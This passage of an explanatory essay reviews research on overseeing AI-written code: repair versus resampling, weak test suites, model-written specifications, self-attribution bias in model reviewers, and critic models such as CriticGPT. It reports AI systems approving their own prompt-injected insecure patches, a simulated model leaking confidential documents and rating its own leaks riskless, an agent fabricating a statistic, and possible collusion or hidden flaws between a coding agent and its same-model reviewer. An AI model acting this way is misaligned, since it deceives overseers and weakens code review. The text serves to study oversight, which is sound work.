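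On those 177, Jha compared three ways of spending 16 attempts: rewriting the suspicious lines, rewriting equally many lines elsewhere (the placebo), and writing a fresh program. Fresh programs solved 40 tasks that targeted edits did not, and the reverse was true for 3. In almost half of the targeted edits, the model reproduced the deleted lines exactly. Targeted edits beat the placebo when Jha pooled the models, but not reliably in any single model. A targeted edit takes about 22 generated tokens (the word fragments that models write), compared with 371 for a fresh program. But 16 targeted edits solved fewer tasks (6.8%) than a single fresh attempt (10.1%).

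Self-correction also did worse than fresh attempts in a fourth model, from another developer, but not in Gemma, one of the original three. This result depends on hidden tests that a working programmer would not have. With visible tests alone, there were too few usable programs to tell whether self-correction still did worse.

For an overseer, the 212 programs matter more than the comparison between edits and fresh attempts, because they mean that 43% of the wrong programs passed every test a user could see. By the earlier formula for the value of an approval, if 80% of programs are right and every right program passes, a pass raises the overseer's confidence in a program from 80% to 90%. Benchmarks usually have limited visible tests, and a pass would be stronger evidence in a project with a thorough suite. That improvement would have to come from the tests, because a better repair prompt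 doesn't make a pass stronger evidence.

### Results that favour repair

Newer and larger models often do better with repair than with resampling. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five rounds of repair with five independent samples on HumanEval. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did better with resampling (79.9% against 76.8%). Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%) and used less than half as many tokens. A third model also did better with repair, and a fourth did equally well with both. Arimbur disagrees with the pessimism about repair of Olausson and colleagues, who used models from 2022 and 2023.

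Arimbur acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The methods differed in more than the feedback, because Arimbur set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero for repair and 0.8 for resampling. The margins are also small, at four problems out of 164 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The breakdown by type of error is perhaps more useful. Models eventually repaired about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined name stops the program with an error message that identifies the problem, whereas the model has to find the cause of a wrong answer itself.

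Jha cites a study with the opposite result, *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 536 failures by teams of AI agents on web tasks, such as looking up information or changing records on a site. Their method looks for a suspicious step, replays the recorded run up to that point, gives an instruction suited to the symptom and lets the agents continue. One intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, while up to three complete reruns repaired 6.90%. The reruns varied a great deal even at a temperature of zero, a setting that can reduce variety. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

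The two studies tested different kinds of repair, which may help explain their different results. Jha's edits filled a gap of a few tokens and left the code on either side unchanged. Luan and colleagues kept the run up to the suspicious step and regenerated everything after it, which is closer to a partial restart. When they restarted from a random step with no diagnosis, they repaired only 3.73%, so the choice of step, the instruction or both must have helped. Generic self-reflection (4.29%) and a separate critic (3.73%) did worse than running the task again. Their study is evidence that well-aimed feedback can beat a rerun, but it used one model and no programming tasks, so it is weaker evidence about code.

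### How far this carries to current coding agents

Much of the evidence against repair comes from models far weaker than those developers now use. There is good reason to expect this problem to fade as models improve, because being anchored to a nearly correct program does little harm. Across six model configurations, Verma found that the penalty for seeing a failed program shrank as first attempts improved, from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks on the first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Six configurations are weak evidence of a trend, but the trend fits Arimbur's results.

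The strongest current models can also act on precise feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met checkable rules, such as an exact word count, and told them of every violation after each draft. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0%. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, succeeded 17.4% of the time, and two large commercial systems, Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, only 69% and 74%. Word counts are much simpler to fix than bugs, but these results show that some models can use correct feedback.

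Agents may not always need this feedback. Dong and Shigida gave models 216 contest problems from the site Codeforces, with at most $2 to spend on each. Independent attempts solved more problems than an agent that could run and debug its code, including when the model was OpenAI's o3. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) tested current agents and reports that forbidding Claude Code to execute anything lowered the share of bugs it resolved by only 1 to 3 percentage points and cut its token use by 56–62%. Letting OpenCode, another coding agent, execute code without restriction tripled its token use on one benchmark for a gain of one point.

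Contest problems are self-contained, and a fresh attempt at one takes little work. On a task that takes an agent a day, discarding everything because of one failed test would be absurd. By Dong and Shigida's rule, repair becomes a better choice as a fresh attempt takes more work. Repair also loses its advantage where almost everything succeeds. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model in Aphale and Singh's experiment recovered from the same 52 of 55 failures with and without advice.

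Small models' losses therefore don't establish a general rule. Seeing failed code probably does current agents little harm, though none of these studies ran a placebo-controlled trial of a frontier agent at equal compute. The problem of incomplete test coverage applies more directly to current agents, because a stronger generator does not add tests to a suite, and a program that passes an incomplete suite may be wrong whoever wrote it.

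### What a pass is worth after many tries

Retrying until the tests pass can produce more correct programs while making a pass less reliable as a sign that a program is correct. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard, and each draft has a 90% chance of being right on an easy task and a 5% chance on a hard one. Every correct program passes the visible tests, and so does one in ten incorrect programs.

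| | Programs that pass | Right | Wrong | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 528 | 475 | 53 | 90% |
| Retry until the tests pass | 1,000 | 667 | 333 | 67% |

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. Easy tasks mostly pass at once, so the extra passes come mainly from hard tasks, where a wrong program has many chances to pass. On the hard tasks in this example, only about a third of the passing programs are right. A benchmark that counts correct programs would show a large improvement, from 475 to 667, but an overseer who sees only the passes would face over six times as many wrong programs.

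İşcan's trial used only tasks that were hard for the models. Blind resampling produced a program that passed the visible tests on 42 tasks, but on 16 of those, no program also passed the hidden tests. When the prompt included the failed program and test facts, the corresponding figures were 35 and 9. Both methods therefore solved 26 tasks, which shows that two methods can tie on tasks solved and still leave an overseer with different numbers of false passes. The numbers are too small to show that feedback makes a pass more trustworthy.

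Luan and colleagues describe a case in which passing the benchmark with a correct answer meant little. The task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but the web pages that the agents retrieved did not contain the data. Agents that reflected on the failure reported that they could not determine the answer. A blind rerun produced an answer of 30%, with a note that the figure relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted it. Only the rerun counted as a success, although the more honest reports would have been more useful to a person relying on the system.

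An overseer can limit the problem by holding back a second set of tests until the loop has finished. In the invented example, a second suite that caught nine in ten of the remaining wrong programs would leave 33 of them, and 95% of the surviving programs would be right. This works only if the loop is not then restarted and run until both suites pass. Recording how many attempts preceded a pass also helps. The calculation assumes that wrong programs pass by accident, and a generator that games the tests will pass more often.

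### Proofs and the specification problem

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone thought to try, formal verification covers every permitted input. Someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then constructs a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker examines each step. The result does not depend on the honesty or competence of whoever wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any faulty step. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers highest in a hierarchy of checks and a model's assessment of itself lowest. They observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order.

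Trying to prove code correct can expose errors that tests miss. The corrected median function, for example, passes every test mentioned so far but crashes on an empty list. An attempt to prove that it never crashes would fail because of that case, and someone would have to change the code or state that the list must not be empty.

The remaining weakness is the specification. A natural specification of a median requires that at least half of the numbers be no larger than the result and at least half be no smaller. The original, faulty function meets this requirement for every non-empty list. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, and three of the four numbers are no larger than 3 while two are no smaller. A checker would rightly accept a proof that the function meets the specification, even though the user wanted 2.5. The specification has to require the average of the two middle values for even-length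 lists, and a person who forgot that case when writing tests could easily forget it again here.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which a specification is good enough to verify one program but still permits wrong ones. Writing a precise specification also takes expert knowledge, and often more effort than verifying the program, so the obvious remedy is to have a model write it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) describes the resulting sequence from requirement to specification to code to verification, and points out that a mistake in the specification can change the goal of the later steps.

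Models do make such mistakes. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for a property to check partway through a program that handles a list of intervals. The model may propose that the length of the list is at least zero. That is true of every list, so the check passes even in faulty runs.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests a harder and more realistic case, in which the model sees both the requirement in ordinary language and code that may be wrong. When the code was wrong, models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak, followed the faulty code, or failed to reveal the mismatch with the requirement. More elaborate prompts did not eliminate these failures. The formal specifications were also worse than HoarePrompt, a method that does not use formal specifications,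 at predicting whether code matched its requirement.

Copying the specification from the code makes the check depend on the model that wrote the code, which the proof checker was supposed to prevent. If one model writes the specification, the program and the proof, the checker can establish that the program meets the specification, but a person still has to compare the specification with what they wanted.

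## When author and reviewer are the same model

Suppose 10% of code changes contain a bug and a reviewer misses 20% of the bugs. Then 2% of all changes carry an undetected bug. If the reviewer shares the author's blind spots and misses 70% of the bugs, 7% do. The general rule is:

```
share of changes with an undetected bug
    = share with a bug × share of those bugs that the reviewer misses
```

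A reviewer's miss rate depends on who wrote the bugs. The reviewer might miss 20% of the bugs in a benchmark but 70% of those a particular author leaves behind.

Developers often use the same model to write and review code. Coding agents review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), and OpenAI's automated reviewer uses the same model that generates the code. Such a reviewer can miss bugs for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

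### The same patch in two places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most released in 2025. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates a patch (a proposed code change) more favourably when the format of the conversation implies that the model wrote it. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's own, and the study compared ratings of the same patch in different positions. In the baseline format, the patch appeared in a user's turn at the start of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response.

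The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. Each project's tests determined whether a patch worked. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When a model rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from 1% in the baseline format to 8% and 11% in the other two.

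The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. In the text, the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them for comparison. Either way, the three figures describe one model rating its own work in three formats.

The models raised their ratings of their own failing patches more than those of their own working ones, which lowered AUROC. This is worse than general leniency because no change to the approval threshold can undo it. If a model instead added one point to every rating of its own work, the order of the patches and the AUROC would stay the same, and a developer could compensate by requiring a higher rating for approval.

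The baseline of 0.99 may overstate the models' ability. Gabriel Wu, commenting on the researchers' LessWrong forum post *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, pointed out that most reviewers seemed to rate GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. He asked whether the tasks were too easy or the models were poor judges. The drop between formats is better evidence than the baseline itself.

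In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues tested whether models would approve unsafe code. They used prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads as it works. They planted comments in the project files, disguised as notes from the maintainers, that steered the model towards insecure code, such as commands that an attacker could hijack. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction, so every patch was unsafe. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the model had written it. The format can therefore greatly change the reviewer's miss rate even when the author, reviewer and patch stay the same.

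The effect was occasionally extreme outside coding. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when they appeared as its own actions. Reversals in which it rated its own actions as riskier were five to ten times rarer.

### Why labels and extra reasoning change little

Telling a model that it wrote a patch had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues kept the insecure patches in a user's turn and changed only the stated author, naming the model itself, another model or no one. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

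A likely reason is that the label changes only how the prompt describes the patch. Without the earlier conversation, a model has no memory of writing the patch, so one described as its own looks like anyone else's. When the patch appears in the model's own earlier turn, the model has already given it as its answer. Khullar and colleagues suggest, but have not established, that this earlier answer acts as a commitment and that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their evaluations.

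Labels can still have some effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate sets of story elements. All ten rated sets labelled "your own selection" higher than sets labelled as another language model's, regardless of who had chosen them. The average difference was about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. As a share of the scale, this is similar to the half-point range in the coding experiment, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Story elements also have no correct answer, which may leave more room for a label to sway the judge.

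Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of its code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. More time should have reduced any leniency caused by haste, but the extra reasoning took place in the same conversation, with the patch still presented as the model's own answer. The bias did weaken with longer reasoning in some cases. They think this may be because the formats strip out the reasoning that led to the patch, so the patch looks less like something the model has just written.

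### Why a fixed test set can miss the bias

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of programs whose faults they already know. This is off-policy evaluation, in which the reviewer judges code that its own model did not write. In on-policy evaluation, it judges code the same model has just written.

When the model rated patches it hadn't written, AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the format makes no difference. Asking for the rating in a follow-up question is also simple and takes little extra computation, because the system can reuse earlier work from the conversation. The developer might then choose a rating threshold that catches 95% of the bad patches in the test set. That threshold would catch a smaller share of the model's own bad patches, but the developer couldn't tell this from the test results.

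If the chart's caption is right, GPT-5 wrote the patches in both tests and only the reviewer changed. That weakens the comparison, because the two reviewers may differ in skill as well as in whether they wrote the patches. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which each model rated its own patches and those of every other model. The bias was concentrated in models' ratings of their own patches. This also counts against the idea that the baseline prompt simply invites harsher ratings, since that should lower the ratings of all patches.

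Off-policy tests sometimes detect the bias. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. With essays on ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models showed the opposite effect on average. They judged an essay they had not written more harshly when the format implied that they had written it. The direction and size of the bias on material a model did not write are therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model's own code.

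A better test has the generator write new code, grades that code with a trusted verifier such as a hidden test suite, and then asks for reviews in the exact format the deployed system will use. The published results do not cover the long sessions in which agents now work. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks with few turns and did not study what happens when a system compresses a long history to save space.

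### What a fresh conversation fixes

The bias depends on where the code appears, and the researchers describe failures of this kind as relatively easy to avoid by moving the material to a new context, such as a new conversation. When Wu asked whether models are more lenient towards their own work than towards other models' work, the researchers posted the baseline ratings for every pairing of author and reviewer. These showed little systematic leniency towards a model's own patches.

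Removing the leniency is not enough to make a model good at finding bugs. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and compared several ways of reviewing them using F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, against 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, reliably worse than the review in a new session.

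An earlier version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over a single review. Song withdrew that conclusion after finding that the records of one run could not be verified as the model's own output. The experiment is small, and by the reasoning above it may understate the benefit of a new session, because its errors were planted rather than made by the model. Starting a new session takes little effort and is worth doing, but this experiment suggests that it leaves most bugs in place, since even the reviewer in the new session found only 27% of the errors.

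A fresh conversation does not give a model information it lacks. If the model has learned that the median is always the element at the middle position, it will approve the faulty median function in any conversation.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A related effect appears when nobody asks the model for a verdict. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response and let the model continue. The errors ranged from trivial slips, such as an answer of 3 to 1 + 1, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The self-correction blind spot is the proportion of the model's ability to correct an error that disappears when the error stands in its own text:

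```
blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's text)
                 / (success rate with the error in the user's text)
```

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. At that level, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message recovers from only about 28% of the same errors in its own response. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

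Tsui traces the effect largely to training data. The conversations that developers use to train ordinary chat models rarely show a speaker making a mistake and then correcting it. Training a model on 5,306 examples of such corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without additional training.

Adding the word "Wait" helped a lot in Tsui's experiment, whereas extra reasoning did little to reduce self-attribution bias. Tsui's models could often correct the error but did not start checking until "Wait" prompted them to, while the reviewers in the coding experiment had already been asked explicitly to check. The two effects also appear under different conditions. Tsui's planted errors produced a large blind spot, but self-attribution bias in code was often weak or absent when someone else had written the patch.

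Planted errors show whether a model uses an ability it has, but they are less informative about the mistakes it makes naturally. Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The tasks were mathematical and factual, and nobody has shown that the same range applies to code. But the result suggests that moving a model's work to a new conversation may expose only a small part of its errors.

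### Whether model judges prefer their own work

Self-preference is when a model acting as a judge tends to choose its own answer over another model's. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same answer differently depending on the answer's position. Self-preference could matter when several models in a system write programs and one of them picks the winner.

Early studies reported that judges favoured their own answers, but a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Later researchers dealt with this by counting only the cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a remaining flaw in that approach. If a judge got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, and it may choose a wrong answer out of uncertainty, whoever wrote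 it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured:

```
self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer
                  − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer
```

On a set of general requests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answer 37.6% of the time, but correcting for the model's uncertainty reduced its measured self-preference to 4.9 percentage points. Across 16 models and nine datasets, including programming problems from MBPP+, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have reported. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 points of the original 43.5% remained.

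Chae and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. Each of their models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so that no judge could recognise its own writing style. Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than those of other models. But the researchers found no overall self-preference after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and how strictly each judge rated, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings.

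Self-preference therefore seems to be real for some models but much smaller than the early studies suggested. For code review, the uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues found may matter more, because a judge that cannot distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones will let bugs through even if it does not favour its own code.

### Errors shared across models

Hiring a different model as the reviewer avoids any bias that depends on authorship, but the new reviewer may still make the author's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models err on the same questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. In its simplest form:

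```
similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)
             / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions, so the second model fails on 55% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 10% if their mistakes were unrelated. If a reviewer tends to accept errors it would have made itself, this overlap raises its miss rate, as the shared blind spots do in the opening example. Goel and colleagues used a refined version of this measure that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

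In one study, nine judge models marked other models' answers to hard questions in 14 subjects without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test.

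Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. If this continues, AI reviewers will share more errors with the models that wrote the code, while people rely more on those reviewers as bugs become harder to find. The evidence comes from models available by early 2025 and measures similarity on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not show that similarity causes the lenient marks. Because models from different developers may make similar mistakes, a team that uses another developer's model as a reviewer should measure how many of its own generator's bugs the reviewer finds.

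### Leniency that looks like collusion

Researchers who study how to control untrustworthy models worry about collusion. A scheming model, one that hides its real aims from its overseers, might recognise that another copy of itself wrote a piece of code and deliberately fail to report a flaw in it. An overseer would see the reviewer approve bad code, just as it would with self-attribution bias.

Khullar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the models they tested were scheming. They conclude that a model shown to have no hidden aims may still fail to report its own bad code, and that a model sparing its own code is not decisive evidence of hidden aims. Other misconduct by reviewers is also a concern. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 disclosed that AI systems assigned to assess other models had themselves shown misaligned behaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic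 Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

Moving the code to a new conversation somewhat helps an overseer tell these explanations apart. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured largely disappears there, whereas a model that meant to protect its own work might recognise the code by its style and stay lenient. Leniency that persists after the move is therefore more worrying, but it does not prove intent, because a reviewer that shares the author's misunderstanding will approve the same bad code in any conversation.

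## Critics that help people review code

A critic's comments can go to a person instead of back to the generator. The person can then check the comments, reject the bad ones and decide what to do about the code. This use of critics has the strongest case for counting as oversight, because it can help someone judge a program better even if nobody changes it. A simple way to test this is to have people judge the same code with and without a critic's help and compare their accuracy. Researchers have seldom done so, and most of the evidence comes from easier measures, such as how many comments people liked or acted on.

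### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues came close to the direct test in 2022, but they used summaries instead of code. Participants received a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and listed everything wrong with the summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and gave lower ratings, with the average for the model's summaries falling from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Because people who see eight critiques might accept some bad ones, the researchers had some writers produce deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. People found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers also judged nearly the same share of the listed flaws valid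 in both groups (71% with critiques and 73% without), so the extra flaws were not mostly false alarms.

This experiment bears on sabotage more directly than most later ones, because a person had tried to hide the flaws. The model hadn't hidden them itself, so it had no incentive to withhold them, yet more than half still went unnoticed. The task was also fairly easy for people, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not hold on harder tasks.

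### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A critic can only help a reader with flaws that it puts into words. A model might rate the faulty median function as probably wrong and still complain only about its variable names. Saunders and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing three abilities on one scale. The model writes two answers to each question, and the comparison depends on how one of them is chosen:

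```
G = average quality when the choice is random
D = average quality when the model's own rating decides
C = average quality when a person decides, by how serious
    the flaws in the model's critiques are
```

D − G is a form of the generation–verification gap, and D − C measures how much the model can recognise but fails to convey in its critiques. If G were 60, D 70 and C 65, D − G would be 10 and D − C would be 5, so the critiques would convey half of what the model could recognise.

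D was higher than C for summaries and logical formulas, and lower for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the difference did not shrink in larger models. Part of this difference may be harmless, since a model can predict from an answer's style that the answer is poor without detecting any particular flaw.

A rating and a critique can also fail on different programs. In later work on code, OpenAI researchers trained a classifier to detect planted bugs. In the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. An overseer can therefore learn more from both signals than from either alone.

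### CriticGPT

That later work was *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), in which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. OpenAI was training ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters were missing bugs. CriticGPT is now obsolete, but this is still the best-known experiment on critics that help people review code.

Ordinary code makes poor training material for a critic because nobody has a full list of its bugs, so a rater cannot tell what a critique has missed. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to plant bugs in ChatGPT's code. In one example, a contractor changed a line that created several separate empty lists so that it created several references to a single list. The program looks right, but changing one list changes all the others. The contractor described the bug as a reviewer would and checked that an existing critic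 missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug they should have identified. The researchers trained a model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rank highly.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each task. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself. They preferred critiques by contractors working with CriticGPT to those by unaided contractors in 60% of comparisons. The critiques contractors wrote with CriticGPT were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's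 comments and seldom added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false claims.

OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people who review code with help from a critic model outperform those without it 60% of the time. This figure is based on which critique a second person preferred, so it doesn't show how often reviewers judged the code correctly. OpenAI also acknowledges that trainers sometimes make mistakes after reading about bugs the critic invented.

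In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues tested directly whether critiques help people judge if a program is correct. For hard programming-contest problems, they paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many programs to find wrong ones convincing enough to challenge people, while the critic had only one attempt at each. Overseers most need help with convincing wrong programs, so this result deserves more weight than its place in an appendix suggests.

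CriticGPT was more useful on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it criticised such an answer, a person who read the critique found a serious problem 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second rater marked such answers down as heavily only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticised. Even so, its critiques directed people to answers that deserved another look.

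The code in these experiments was short, usually a few hundred tokens in a single file, and most bugs were confined to a single spot. A coding agent may change dozens of files at once.

### A reviewer for everyday use

OpenAI's current approach, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, grew out of CriticGPT. Its reviewer can open any file in a project and run code, because a change that looks correct can still break something elsewhere. For example, if a developer makes a median function return a decimal, another file that uses the result as a position in a list will crash. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the whole project and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Training GPT-5 specifically for review improved it further.

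The researchers wanted the reviewer to make a comment only if reading it would be worth a developer's time. They wrote the value of a comment as:

```
P(correct) × cost saved
    − cost of human checking
    − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Write p for the chance that the comment is correct, S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm. The value is positive when:

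```
p > (V + F) / (S + F)
```

Suppose checking a comment takes 20 minutes and a false alarm loses the equivalent of another 30 in time and trust. If a bug would take 300 minutes to fix later, a comment pointing it out is worth making when it has more than a 15% chance of being right. If a spelling mistake in a private notebook would waste five minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example of a correct comment with negative value.

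A reviewer's recall is the share of real bugs that it finds, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs. Reporting weaker suspicions raises recall and usually lowers precision. OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because developers bypass a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms. Teams can change the balance with written instructions.

This design is poorly suited to catching sabotage. If a planted flaw could waste 30,000 minutes of work, the formula favours reporting a suspicion even if it has only a one in 600 chance of being right. Almost all such reports would be false, and developers would soon stop reading them. OpenAI answers that a check protects nobody if people switch it off, and that code review is only one layer of defence. Other layers monitor the agent's reasoning and actions. This is a good reason to ship a precise reviewer, but when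 such a reviewer reports nothing, that is weak evidence that nobody has planted a flaw.

### Why training needs a different checker

OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code, but Trębacz and colleagues argue against using the same checker for training and for reviewing developers' code. During training, a false alarm uses some computation but no human attention, so the checker can be oversensitive. It also has extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer has to work with incomplete specifications and unwritten conventions, and each false alarm makes the developer less patient with it.

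A single checker used both to train a code generator and to review code for developers could do both jobs badly. One tuned to avoid false alarms would miss too many mistakes during training. An oversensitive one would annoy developers, and training against it might lead the generator to write overly cautious or stylised code. Developers' approval of the released reviewer is therefore weak evidence about the checks used to train the generator.

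### What the deployment figures measure

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, though it gives no figure.

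These numbers show that many developers find the comments worth acting on, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, because a missed bug produces no comment. To estimate recall, Trębacz and colleagues had to use known bugs, which an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They varied how much computation the new reviewer could use to look for them. Even with little computation, it found a large share of the serious ones. The test did not include bugs that the earlier reviewer had missed.

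Recall was lower on Codex's code than on human code, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. The researchers suggest only that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. A likely reason is that Codex has already avoided or fixed the mistakes it notices easily, so the ones left in its code take more searching, while people still make some mistakes that are obvious to a model. Shared blind spots could also contribute, since the same model writes and reviews the code. A team that cuts the reviewer's budget to save money loses the most protection on the code that its agents wrote.

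Because Codex and its reviewer share a model, Codex might also learn to write code with problems its reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement of this", so they instead compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in human code. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both and that oversight has not meaningfully weakened.

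The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Suppose Codex hid a flaw in five of 1,000 pull requests and the reviewer missed all five. The comment rate would stay at about 36%, and authors would act on the comments as often as before. If Codex hid many more flaws, the comment rate might fall, but it would also fall if Codex wrote better code. Counting later bug fixes would reveal missed mistakes that cause trouble, but not a weakness that stays dormant until someone exploits it. Planting known flaws in Codex's code and counting how many the reviewer finds would be a better measure.

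Anthropic's figures have similar limits. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic uses a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. The share of its pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and a person still decides whether to approve each change. In one case, the agents warned that a one-line change would break a service's login system, and the engineer later said they would have missed it. Engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, so the true error rate could be higher.

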